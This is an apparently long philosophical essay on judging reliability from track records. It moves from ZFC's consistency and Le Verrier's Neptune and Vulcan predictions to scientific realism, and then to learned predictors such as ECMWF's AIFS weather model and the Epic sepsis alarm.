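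Taylor (2013), in *A proof that ZFC has no any omega-models*, answered the Riemann objection by pointing to an asymmetry between the Riemann hypothesis and measurable cardinals. Nobody has found a contradiction in ZFC plus the Riemann hypothesis, or in ZFC plus its denial, but that just means the problem is hard. If ZFC is consistent with the existence of measurable cardinals, it is also consistent with their non-existence, but nobody has shown the reverse. Taylor therefore counts the failure to find a contradiction in ZFC plus a measurable cardinal as some evidence that the theory is consistent. The asymmetry distinguishes the two cases, but it doesn't show that a contradiction would be easy to find if there were one.

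It may help more to compare the search for a proof of Fermat's theorem with the search for a contradiction in ZFC. A proof of Fermat's theorem has to reach one particular conclusion. A contradiction in ZFC could appear in any field because, as the French mathematicians who wrote as Nicolas Bourbaki observed, a contradiction in any theory founded on sets is a contradiction in set theory. Any mathematician who derives a false result and can't find the mistake would be on the way to discovering a contradiction. Many more people are therefore taking part in the second search, most of them without knowing it.

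Levy thinks that belief requires a proof or a reliable intuition, so even strong evidence of this sort isn't enough. By the same standard, he won't believe that Goldbach's conjecture holds even for the first even number that nobody has checked. His standard is coherent but very strict. Someone who adopts it can still rely on ZFC without believing that it is consistent, just as the post office manager could rely on a reading she thought only probably right.

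### Small numbers and short proofs

Computers have confirmed Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to about 4 × 10¹⁸. Those numbers all come from the beginning of an infinite sequence, and a number's size affects its properties. Frege thought this made induction about numbers less trustworthy than induction about things in space, where one place is much like another. Paseau calls this worry *size-scepticism*.

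The fact that no one has found a contradiction in set theory doesn't prove that there is none, because a mathematical pattern can hold in every case checked and still fail. For example, a formula usually written Li(x) estimates how many primes there are up to x. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the formula gives about 78,627. The estimate was slightly too high in every case anyone had checked, but in 1914 John Littlewood proved that it is sometimes too low. The first such case is below about 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, a bound far beyond the numbers people can check one by one.

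For Goldbach's conjecture, though, the bias probably runs the other way. The number 10 is the sum of two primes in two ways and 100 in six, and computer evidence suggests that every even number from 100,000 upwards has at least 500 ways. A rough calculation explains the trend:

1. There are about N/ln N primes up to N, where ln N is the natural logarithm of N.
2. These form about ½(N/ln N)² pairs.
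3. Almost all the pairs add up to one of the N even numbers up to 2N.
4. So a typical even number in that range is the sum of two primes in about N/(2(ln N)²) ways.

For N = 1,000,000 this is about 2,600, and it keeps growing as N increases. Any exception should be among the small numbers, which computers have checked. The calculation isn't a proof, because it assumes that primes are distributed roughly as if at random.

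Paseau also gives a more general reason to doubt size-scepticism. Suppose the numbers are divided into infinitely many blocks, and someone is 70 per cent confident that the conjecture holds in all of them. If 36 blocks each had a 1 per cent chance of containing an exception, given that the earlier blocks contained none, the chance that all 36 had none would be 0.99³⁶, which is slightly less than 0.70. So at most 35 blocks can be that risky. Anyone who gives the conjecture a decent chance must therefore think that nearly all the distant blocks are very unlikely to contain an exception. A sceptic can still say that 70 per cent was too high.

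The same worry applies to ZFC, since every proof examined so far is short compared with most possible proofs. Paseau doubts that a proof's length matters in the way a number's size does, and thinks nobody has yet made the case that it does. He finds more room for scepticism if we sort proofs by the axioms they use. Someone might distrust the axiom of *replacement*, which lets us replace each member of a set with some other set and collect the results into a new set. To that person, a million proofs that don't use replacement would be little evidence about those that do.

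If Feferman is right about how little set theory most mathematicians need, their experience mostly tests weaker axioms, and testing the full strength of ZFC depends much more on the few hundred people who study sets for their own sake. This seems to be the most serious weakness in the argument from survival.

### A picture of the universe of sets

Many set theorists think they have a better reason to trust the axioms than the fact that no one has found a contradiction. They picture sets as forming in stages. At the first stage there is only the empty set. Each later stage forms every possible set of things from earlier stages, and the stages continue even after infinitely many have passed. A set's members must come from an earlier stage than the set, so no set is a member of itself. Russell's set would therefore have to contain every set. It can't form at any stage, because there is always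 a later stage with new sets.

If this picture makes sense, the axioms that describe it are consistent, because nothing could fit a contradictory description. The logician Martin Davis said he knew no other reason to believe ZFC is consistent. Parsons replied that the axioms had been passing tests for years before anyone stated the picture clearly.

But Frege presumably thought that his conception of sets made sense too. Paseau replies that only a few logicians had read Frege's work before Russell refuted it, whereas thousands of people have worked with the picture of stages for decades and still agree about it. He considers this perhaps the strongest evidence for consistency. He adds that the argument is also partly inductive, because we know only from past cases that theories based on clear pictures tend to be consistent. Even an instrumentalist can use the argument, because a picture can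 be coherent without being true.

The picture supports replacement less clearly than some other axioms, because it is unclear whether the stages go on far enough to make replacement true. This may be why Boolos defended the axiom by its consequences. Levy also warns that people can't accept only the convenient parts of an intuition. He argues that someone who doubts the axiom of choice should also doubt the consistency of even a theory much weaker than ZFC, because belief in the axiom and belief in the theory's consistency depend on the same idea of making arbitrary choices.

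### If someone found a contradiction

In 2011 Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, claimed to have a proof that Peano arithmetic was inconsistent, and that even a small part of primitive recursive arithmetic was. If he had been right, Gentzen's proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent would have been worthless, because it uses primitive recursive arithmetic. Chow reports that Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a fatal error soon afterwards. Nelson withdrew the claim but said that the consistency of arithmetic was still an open problem. His attempt slightly strengthens the argument from survival, since it shows that at least one able mathematician was looking for a contradiction where most people would least expect one.

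If someone derived a contradiction from ZFC, ZFC would prove every statement and its denial. A proof from ZFC would then be no reason to believe a theorem, but mathematicians could keep the theorem if they could prove it from weaker axioms. They would find which axioms the contradiction depended on and try to do without one of them, much as Zermelo restricted Frege's assumption that every property determines a set.

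If set theory turned out to be inconsistent, how much mathematicians lost would depend on which axiom was at fault. It could not be the axiom of choice alone, because Gödel proved that if the other axioms are consistent, adding choice does not create a contradiction. If the axiom of replacement was at fault, most mathematics would survive, because most proofs don't need it. But set theorists would lose Martin's theorem that every Borel game is determined, since Friedman showed that any proof of the theorem must use replacement. If even the axioms of arithmetic were inconsistent, mathematicians would have to abandon or rework a large part of ordinary mathematics.

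Wiman guesses that any contradiction would lie at the fringes of the subject, as the early paradoxes did. Engineers would probably notice very little. People have tested engineering calculations against real bridges and circuits, independently of set theory, and much of that record is older than ZFC.

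## Newton's theory of gravity, Neptune and Mercury

Nobody has found a contradiction in ZFC, but astronomers did eventually find an error in Newton's theory of gravity. According to the theory, any two bodies attract each other with a force of GMm/r², where M and m are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In the nineteenth century, Uranus and Mercury strayed from the paths that astronomers had calculated from this law. Both times the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and inferred that an unseen planet was pulling on the one he could see. Neptune turned out to be pulling on Uranus, but no unseen planet was responsible for Mercury's motion.

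### Uranus and Neptune

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Other astronomers had recorded it as far back as 1690 without realising it was a planet, and nobody could find an orbit that fitted both the old and new observations. By 1845 Uranus was increasingly far from its predicted path, and some people wondered whether the law of gravity still held so far from the Sun.

*Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (Laskar, 2017) follows Le Verrier's reasoning through his papers to the French Academy of Sciences. Le Verrier first recalculated how Jupiter and Saturn pull on Uranus, which reduced the discrepancy between its predicted and observed positions but didn't remove it. He would consider changing Newton's law of gravity only as a last resort, because earlier proposals to change it had always failed on closer examination of the facts. Clairaut had proposed a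 change in 1747 to explain the Moon's motion, then withdrew it when he found that the error was in his own approximation. Le Verrier also ruled out a resisting ether, a large moon and a comet, which left a planet beyond Uranus as the remaining explanation.

Le Verrier started by assuming that the undiscovered planet was twice as far from the Sun as Uranus. He took the figure from Bode's law, a numerical pattern in the distances of the known planets that no theory explained. He then worked out what orbit and mass would best explain Uranus's path. Johann Galle received his prediction in Berlin on 23 September 1846 and found Neptune that night, less than a degree from the predicted position.

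The predicted orbit was much less accurate. Le Verrier had put Neptune's average distance from the Sun at 36 times the Earth's and insisted that it was at least 35 times, but it is about 30. He had also estimated the planet's mass at twice its true value. In 1848 Jacques Babinet told the Academy that nobody still believed the planet Galle had found was the one Le Verrier had calculated. Le Verrier replied that the motion of Uranus had determined Neptune's direction much more precisely than its distance, because a planet assumed to be too far away can still exert the right pull if it is also assumed to be too heavy.

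*Two Wrongs Make One Right* (2025) criticizes philosophers for rarely considering whether a theory might succeed by coincidence. Le Verrier's errors partly cancelled out, but he could explain why they would. Galle's discovery was therefore good evidence for the law of gravity and for an unseen planet, though not for the details of its orbit.

### Mercury and Vulcan

The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun, its *perihelion*, moves slowly around the Sun. Le Verrier calculated that the pull of the other planets should move it by about 527 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1859 he compared his calculations with 21 observations of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun. The two matched almost perfectly if he added another 38 arcseconds a century to the calculated movement. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* reports that Simon Newcomb raised this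 extra amount to about 43 arcseconds in 1882. At that rate, the unexplained drift takes more than 8,000 years to reach one degree.

Le Verrier could have explained the drift by assuming that Venus was a tenth heavier, but a heavier Venus would have changed the tilt of the Earth's axis too much. He instead proposed a planet inside Mercury's orbit or, because someone should already have seen a planet crossing the Sun, a swarm of smaller bodies. That December an amateur astronomer, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to say that he had seen a planet cross the Sun in March. Le Verrier turned up unannounced at his house, questioned him, inspected his instruments, and then reported the sighting to the Academy. He called the planet Vulcan and kept looking for it for years, but it doesn't exist. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) says that a Vulcan with a seventeenth of Mercury's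 mass couldn't have caused the drift, and that it would have needed 1.6 times Mercury's mass, in which case people might have noticed it in antiquity.

Asaph Hall found that replacing r² in Newton's law with r^2.00000016 would produce Mercury's extra drift, as *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024) explains. But he had chosen the exponent to fit Mercury, and the same change would also turn the Moon's orbit by roughly 140 arcseconds a century. Ernest Brown's work on the Moon had ruled that out by 1903.

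Albert Einstein explained the drift in 1915 with general relativity, in which mass curves space and time. On each orbit the perihelion advances by an extra angle, in radians, of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the orbit and e measures how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times a century, which gives 43 arcseconds. Einstein had no exponent to adjust, since astronomers already knew every quantity in the formula.

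Le Verrier's inference was reasonable both times. Newton's theory had an even better record in 1859 than in 1846, because it now included the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers could tell the two cases apart by looking for each planet with a telescope, which didn't require them to assume that Newton was right.

### Whether success would be a miracle

The director of the Berlin observatory told Le Verrier that Neptune was the most brilliant proof of universal attraction imaginable. *Scientific realists* make a similar inference about science in general. They hold that the successful theories of developed sciences are at least roughly true, and that most of the things they describe exist. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) disputes this argument.

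Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that the success of current theories is no more surprising than mice running away from cats. Mice that didn't run left no descendants, and scientists discard theories that predict badly. This selection explains why textbooks are full of successful theories, but not why any particular theory succeeds. If an office hires only people who pass a typing test, its staff will type well, but the test doesn't explain how any of them learned to type. Astronomers had accepted Newton's law long before it led them to Neptune, so selection alone doesn't explain that success.

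Van Fraassen can add that Newton's law captured real regularities in how planets move, whether or not it was right about why they move that way. That seems enough to explain why it successfully predicted Neptune. The theory wasn't exactly true, so realists can't explain its success by saying it was, and they have to explain what made it roughly true.

Laudan denied that a theory's success is good evidence that it is even roughly true. His examples include the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, the phlogiston theory of burning, and the ether that was supposed to carry light. These theories were successful for a time, even though the things they described don't exist. He guessed that for every successful theory whose basic entities we still believe in, there were six whose entities we don't. The *pessimistic induction* is the conclusion that today's successful theories are probably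 false too. Laudan also pointed out that theories about real things can fail for a long time. Eighteenth-century atomic theory did so badly that most chemists gave it up.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* objects that nobody knows where the ratio of six to one comes from, and that Laudan's examples aren't a random sample. It describes Moti Mizrahi's attempt to do better. He collected 124 theories and picked 40 at random. Scientists had abandoned only 15 per cent of the 40 and still accepted 72 per cent. But an accepted theory may still be false. A similar survey in 1860 would have counted Newton's theory of gravity as accepted.

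### Alternatives nobody had thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford is pessimistic for a different reason. Scientists often argue for a theory by eliminating its rivals, but they can eliminate only the rivals they have thought of. He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later turned out to be better supported, and calls this the problem of *unconceived alternatives*.

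Le Verrier argued by elimination about both Uranus and Mercury. The possibilities he considered for Uranus included the right answer. For Mercury, he and his contemporaries considered a heavier Venus, an inner planet, a swarm of small bodies and a slightly different force law, but not the curvature of space and time. Testing those possibilities more carefully would not have led them to the right answer.

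Some realists reply that only the parts of a theory that produce its successes need to be roughly true, and that these parts tend to survive. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos defend versions of this *selective realism*. John Worrall defends a more specific view, *structural realism*, on which the mathematical structure survives. For example, Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a surface reflects by assuming that light is a vibration in the ether. His equations reappeared in James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism with a different interpretation.

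Newton's law survived in a similar way. Einstein's equations give almost the same results when gravity is weak and bodies move slowly compared with light. Einstein himself used Newton's law to account for the part of Mercury's drift that the other planets cause.

Kyle Stanford objects that realists use present theories to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts made it successful, so naturally the two coincide. Psillos answers that one can work out what made a theory successful without knowing what replaced it. He seems partly right about Newton's theory. Newton declined to say what causes gravity, and Le Verrier's calculations didn't require a cause, so an astronomer in 1859 could have set that question aside. But those calculations all used the inverse-square law, which was the part that needed correcting. A selective realist can say that the law survived as an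 approximation that holds under certain conditions, but in 1859 nobody knew what those conditions were.

### How many candidate theories are true

Colin Howson argued in 2000 that even if success is a good test of truth, the no-miracles argument leaves out an essential factor, the *base rate* of true theories, which is how common they are to begin with.

Suppose scientists consider 1,000 theories, of which 1 per cent are true. True theories always succeed, and false ones succeed 5 per cent of the time. All 10 true theories succeed, but so do about 50 of the 990 false ones, so a successful theory has about a 17 per cent chance of being true (10 in 60). Someone who noticed only that false theories rarely succeed might have guessed 95 per cent. That guess would be correct if half the theories were true. If a tenth were true, the chance would be 69 per cent.

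Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, compare this to screening for a disease. Doctors can find out how common the disease is because infected patients eventually develop symptoms, but a true theory never shows any sign of being true beyond the successes that realists already count. If realists had some other way to know how many theories are true, they wouldn't need the no-miracles argument. If they assume that many are, they are assuming much of what they want to prove. Looking only at the theories scientists now accept doesn't help, because scientists chose them partly for their success.

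The pessimistic induction has the same weakness. In the example above, false theories make up 83 per cent of the successful ones, which is close to Laudan's ratio. Success is still a useful test, because it raises a theory's chance of being true from 1 per cent to 17 per cent.

Michael Devitt replies in *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) that realists defend only well-established theories, not scientific theories in general. This restriction probably does raise the base rate, just as screening only people who have been near an infected patient would. But few theories have been better established than Newton's was in 1859.

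Another reply is that good theories pass many tests. If a false theory had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing each test, only two or three of the 990 false theories would pass two, and a theory that passed both would have an 80 per cent chance of being true. But the tests aren't independent. A false theory that is very nearly right about planets will pass almost every test involving them. Newton's theory passed a great many such tests, which was excellent evidence that it would do well on similar ones, but much weaker evidence that it was exactly true.

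### Relying on a theory that isn't true

Engineers still plan the paths of spacecraft mainly with Newtonian mechanics, and add small relativistic corrections when they need high precision. They can do this safely because they can use general relativity to estimate roughly how large Newton's errors are. The quantity GM/(c²r), where r is the distance from the centre of a mass M, is a rough guide for slow-moving bodies. For the Sun's gravity, it is about one part in 3 billion at Neptune and one in 40 million at Mercury. It can be about a sixth at the surface of a neutron star, the collapsed core of a dead star, where Newton's theory is badly wrong.

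Before 1915, astronomers had compared Newton's theory with the motions of planets at every distance from Mercury to Neptune and found only tiny errors. They could correct the largest error without understanding its cause, as Le Verrier did when he added 38 arcseconds a century to the movement of Mercury's perihelion and got the planet's crossings of the Sun right. If someone in 1900 had been able to launch a probe to Mars, they could reasonably have relied on Newton's law, because astronomers had already tested it in the region the probe would travel through.

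Astronomers couldn't know where the law would start to fail. In 1846 people suspected that it might fail far from the Sun, but the error turned out to be larger close to the Sun. Mercury's drift didn't settle where the law would fail, because Mercury was the fastest and lightest planet as well as the closest to the Sun, and any of these could have been the reason. If the proposed planet Vulcan had existed, the law might not have been wrong at all.

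Suppose an astronomer in 1900 had used Newton's theory to calculate how much the Sun bends a ray of starlight that just grazes it, treating light as a stream of fast particles. He would have got about 0.87 arcseconds, when the true figure is about 1.75. The theory's record with planets would have given him little reason to expect an error of that size, because nobody had tested it on anything moving at the speed of light.

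Physicists are now in a similar position with general relativity. Laskar reports that it matches the drift of the planets' perihelia to within a few parts in 100,000. Most physicists expect the theory to fail somewhere, because nobody has fully combined it with quantum theory. They know how accurate it has been in tests, but they don't yet have a better theory from which to work out how far beyond those tests they can rely on it.

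## Learned predictors in weather forecasting and hospital care

Users of a learned method can't read its law and ask where it might fail, as people who doubted Newton's theory could, so they depend more heavily on the method's record. Weather forecasters can build a good record quickly, but in hospitals treatment often changes the outcome that was predicted, which makes the prediction hard to check.

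### Forecasts scored every day

For decades, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has predicted the weather by solving equations for how air moves, warms and carries moisture. In February 2025 it began issuing operational forecasts from a learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside those from its physics-based model.

Engineers trained AIFS mainly on about four decades of past weather. No instrument has measured the whole atmosphere, so they used a reconstruction called ERA5, which combines old observations with a physics-based model to estimate wind, temperature, pressure and humidity all over the globe. AIFS takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and gives a state six hours ahead. The training routine then adjusts the model to reduce an error of roughly this form:

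L = (1/N) Σ wᵢ(x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)².

Here x̂ᵢ is the forecast of one quantity at one place, xᵢ is the value in the reconstruction, wᵢ is a weight for how much that value matters, and N is the number of values. The model makes longer forecasts by using each forecast as the starting point for the next, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps.

A model trained to minimize squared error tends to smooth out extremes. Suppose a storm may or may not hit a town, so the wind there will be either 60 or 20 knots, with equal chances. A forecast of 60 is exactly right half the time and 40 knots off the other half, so its average squared error is 800. A forecast of 40 is always 20 knots off, so its average squared error is only 400, even though it is never right.

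In July 2025 ECMWF added a version that produces a set of different forecasts. It is trained with a score whose standard form is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome, minus half the average distance between the forecasts themselves. Lower scores are better. If the wind turns out to be 60 knots, two forecasts of 40 together score 20, while a forecast of 60 and a forecast of 20 together score 10. This reduces the incentive to hedge within a single forecast.

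ECMWF scores each forecast against its later estimate of what the weather was. That estimate comes partly from the physics-based model, so an error they share could go unnoticed. Weather balloons and ground stations provide a more independent check. The learned and physics-based models are also scored on the same days, so neither benefits from weather that is easier to forecast.

When ECMWF launched AIFS, it reported that the system outperformed physics-based models by up to 20 per cent on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. However, AIFS works on a coarser grid, with points about 30 kilometres apart instead of 9, and it still relies on the older system to estimate the starting conditions for each forecast.

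### Storms stronger than any in training

Daily scores come mostly from ordinary weather, but people most need warning of the worst storms. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether a learned model could predict storms stronger than any it had trained on. They trained several versions of FourCastNet, an earlier model than AIFS, on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, and another had the same data with every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above (winds of at least 178 kilometres an hour) removed. They tested both on Category 5 storms (at least 252 kilometres an hour) from 2018 to 2023.

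The version trained without strong storms could not forecast them accurately. It often predicted a storm, but one no stronger than Category 2. Its overall accuracy for global weather was about the same as that of the version trained on everything, so the problem would not have shown up in the usual scores.

The researchers also trained versions of the model without strong storms from just one ocean basin, such as the North Atlantic. These versions could predict Category 5 storms there with some skill, apparently because they had trained on similar storms elsewhere. This surprised the researchers because the data also include storm locations. A forecaster can therefore be somewhat more confident in the model's predictions for a kind of storm new to one region than for a storm stronger than any on record.

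A physics-based model can also get a record storm wrong, especially on a coarse grid. But its equations for how pressure drives wind don't depend on anyone having seen such a storm.

### The Epic sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic, an American company that supplies hospitals with patient-record software, sold a model that regularly calculated each patient's risk of sepsis and could alert staff. Hundreds of hospitals used it.

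In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7 per cent. The researchers measured how often the model gave a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team found 0.63.

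At the alert level used in the study, the model flagged 6,971 stays, and 843 of them involved sepsis. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and the model still missed two thirds of the cases. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, the patients an alarm could have helped most. Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it.

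A larger Michigan study, by Fahad Kamran and colleagues in 2024, found that the model's performance depended heavily on when its score was taken. The model did well over a patient's whole stay, with a figure of about 0.87, but the figure fell to 0.62 for scores taken before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model did little better than chance before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. It seems to have been responding partly to signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

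The news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had revised the model. The new version used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan figures describe the original model, so they don't measure how well a retrained version works in another hospital.

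### Why a good score may not carry over

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) mentions two common reasons why models with good test scores fail in use: conditions change, or the model has relied on a misleading feature of the data. The sepsis alarm probably failed for both reasons.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes several ways distribution shift can happen in a hospital. New record-keeping software may store the same information in a different format. Wealthier people with different illnesses may move into the neighbourhood. If a celebrity announces that she has a rare disease, many more people may ask for tests, and a model trained before the announcement will have had few patients like them in its training data.

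Even a shift that leaves the model's skill unchanged can make its alerts less useful. At Michigan the alarm caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases and flagged 17 per cent of other patients. Suppose it does exactly the same on a ward where only 2 per cent of patients develop sepsis. The share of alerts that are correct is then

(0.02 × 0.33) / (0.02 × 0.33 + 0.98 × 0.17),

or about 4 per cent. Staff would have to check about 26 flagged patients to find one with sepsis, instead of eight.

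Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described a different problem in 2020, which they called *underspecification*: the data and the test score may not determine which model one ends up with. They illustrated it with an epidemic. While nearly everyone can still catch a disease, infections grow at a daily rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each patient infects per day and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. Suppose the observed rate is 0.1. That fits β = 0.3 and D = 5, but it fits β = 0.15 and D = 20 equally well. In the standard model, the share of people infected at the peak is

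1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD.

The first pair gives R = 1.5 and a peak of about 6 per cent, and the other gives R = 3 and a peak of about 30 per cent. Someone with only the early figures could not tell which peak to expect.

A neural network may have millions of adjustable values, so many settings can fit the data equally well. Researchers trained networks to detect eye disease in photographs, changing only the random numbers used in training. The networks scored similarly on ordinary test images, but their scores differed much more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. A larger test set of ordinary images would not have helped to choose between them.

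### Whether past accuracy is enough

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, but not by past accuracy alone. The record of deep learning as a whole is no help, because nobody knows how many attempts to train a good model have failed. A particular model's score on held-out examples is better evidence, but he thinks it is still not enough, partly because of underspecification. Extreme events are also much more common in many kinds of real data than a bell curve would suggest, so even a large test set will leave out many that can occur.

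He then considers whether scientists could trust a model as they trust an instrument. A Geiger counter detects radiation because a charged particle passing through a gas sets off a cascade of electrons. People can rely on such a process without understanding it, once careful tests have established the conditions in which the instrument works. Galileo, for example, kept improving his telescopes although nobody could yet explain refraction properly.

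A computer simulation has no physical link to its subject, but scientists trust it because they know which equations it solves and when the method of solving them is sound. Duede argues that deep learning also lacks a physical link to its subject, and that although anyone can inspect the arithmetic, nobody can state the general rules it follows or say where they stop applying.

Duede also argues that scientists cannot trust a model as they trust an expert. A physicist can reasonably believe a theorem because a respected mathematician proved it and referees checked the proof, so somebody has examined the reasons. Even if a model had reasons, nobody could examine them. Researchers have techniques for finding which parts of an input most affected an output, but they then have to guess at a reason from how the output changes. Duede concludes that relying on deep learning needs a new kind of justification,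 and he is hopeful about experiments on the models themselves.

Duede's argument is convincing against anyone who calls a model reliable without saying for what, but less so against a forecaster who claims only that AIFS will do about as well this week as in thousands of similar weeks. Duede accepts that tests could establish the limits of a telescope that nobody understood, and a trained model is also a fixed procedure that people can test. Instruments and models may differ only in degree. A mercury thermometer's behaviour depends on a few conditions, whereas a weather model takes in millions of numbers, and nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the combinations. Sun and his colleagues found one of FourCastNet's limits, but only because they thought to look for it.

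### Evidence besides the record

Durán and Formanek look for further evidence outside the program. Their view, *computational reliabilism*, is that people are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, and that people can judge this without following its steps. They list four sources of evidence:

- tests that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the world
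- agreement with models built in other ways
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge

They also require reasons for trusting these sources, which ordinary reliabilism does not.

Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, although one followed individual people and the other divided the population into groups linked by travel. The simulation with groups had 5 to 10 per cent more of the population infected, which its creators could explain by its less detailed representation of who meets whom. Such agreement is weaker evidence if the models could share a mistake. Most learned weather models train on the same dataset, ERA5, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem.

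The history of implementations covers the techniques a program uses as well as the program's own results. Programmers reuse designs that have worked and avoid those that have failed. Durán's example of a failure is Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients overdoses because its makers had not tested the software properly. A new program built on designs that have worked can therefore start with some evidence in its favour, though a technique that worked in one field may fail in another.

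Durán later extended the view to learned methods. He groups the evidence into technical performance, fit with scientific knowledge, and acceptance after debate and testing, so a record is only part of it. He adds that a program may be reliable in one place but not in another. Hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, and found that only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. The local doctors could have been wrong, so this disagreement doesn't prove that Watson's recommendations were.

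The main difficulty is weighing such different kinds of evidence, and Durán has no general rule for it. Before 2021, a hospital manager could have said that the sepsis alarm's maker reported good scores, that experts had built it, and that hundreds of hospitals used it. One independent test rightly counted for more than all of that, because it was the test a poor alarm was most likely to fail.

Another objection, from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, is that a few terrible mistakes can undermine trust in a program even if they hardly affect its success rate. In one case, NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name.

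Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that people should first run the program again. If the mistake doesn't recur, it may have been a random fault, and they can keep their opinion of the program. If it does recur, they should find out which evidence of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. They might conclude, for example, that a face-recognition program is reliable only for people without masks.

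This is sensible advice for repairing a program, but it is less helpful as a defence of the program's reliability, because people could call any program reliable if they excluded each kind of case in which it had failed. A claim that a program is reliable under certain conditions is useful only if people can state those conditions before the next failure.

### Updates, doctors and users

Engineers can respond to distribution shift by retraining a model on newer data, but the existing track record is then that of a different model. Hatherley points out that even small changes to the training data, or to their order, can greatly alter a model's behaviour. Two patients with identical symptoms might get different diagnoses before and after an update, or at two hospitals that had each retrained the same model on their own patients' data, as Epic advised.

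This problem can arise even when the new version is more accurate on average. Suppose the old version was right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the new one is right in 930, but the new one gets 60 of the old version's 900 correct cases wrong. Engineers measure this with a *compatibility score*, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Here it is 840/900, or about 93 per cent. A doctor who had learned when to trust the old version will be unprepared for those 60 mistakes. Hatherley cites experiments in which people working with a model did markedly worse just after an update, until they had learned how the new version behaved.

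Weather forecasters can deal with updates to a learned predictor more easily than hospitals can. They can run the new version on data from past years and compare its forecasts with the weather that followed, which their earlier forecasts did not affect. A hospital can also run a new version on old records, but what happened to those patients depended partly on how doctors treated them.

If a doctor and a model disagree, a reliabilist might advise following whichever is more reliable. Hatherley replies that the answer may depend on which group of patients is considered. The model could be more reliable for the population as a whole, but the doctor more reliable for local patients or for those with a particular disease, and the patient belongs to all these groups. This is the generality problem again, and here it affects which treatment the patient gets. The track record can still guide the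 choice in some cases, such as when the model does better in every relevant group with enough cases to judge.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that a program should be assessed together with its user, by how often that person ends up with a true belief after using it. They describe a rescue robot that labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may take this as certain, while one who knows the robot's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable process for another. They also think the required success rate should rise with the harm a mistake could do. Since most users can't judge this for themselves, they want independent certifiers to test the program and its users together.

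### Predicting well without working alike

Like Ptolemy's tables, a learned model can predict a system well without working the way that system does. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this would be true even of a perfectly reliable model. Scientists judge reliability by comparing predictions with outcomes, and they learn about the model by explaining what it does. Neither step examines what caused the outcomes, so even a perfect explanation of a perfectly reliable model would not establish that the actual causes resemble the model's steps. To show that, scientists need other evidence, such as an established theory or an experiment on the system itself.

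Oh and Jin accept that reliability is enough for someone who only wants predictions. A farmer deciding when to cut hay doesn't need to know whether AIFS has captured the physics of rain. It matters more to a forecaster facing a storm stronger than any on record. Patterns that fit past storms may fail in a stronger one, so the forecaster has more reason to trust a model that has captured how pressure drives wind than one that has only found such patterns.

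Researchers have tested whether learned weather models capture physics by giving them artificial weather. When Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam added heat to the tropics and small disturbances elsewhere in Pangu-Weather, a model from the Chinese company Huawei, it responded much as physical theory predicts. Tobias Selz and George Craig found that the same model did not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, known as the butterfly effect. The model seems to have captured some of the physics and missed some, which the researchers could not have learned from its forecast scores.

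### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Medicine has long relied on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to treat bipolar disorder since the mid-twentieth century, and researchers are still unsure why it works. In 2019, Alex John London used this history to argue against requiring every computer program used in medicine to be explainable. He thought that carefully testing a program's accuracy could matter more than explaining how it works.

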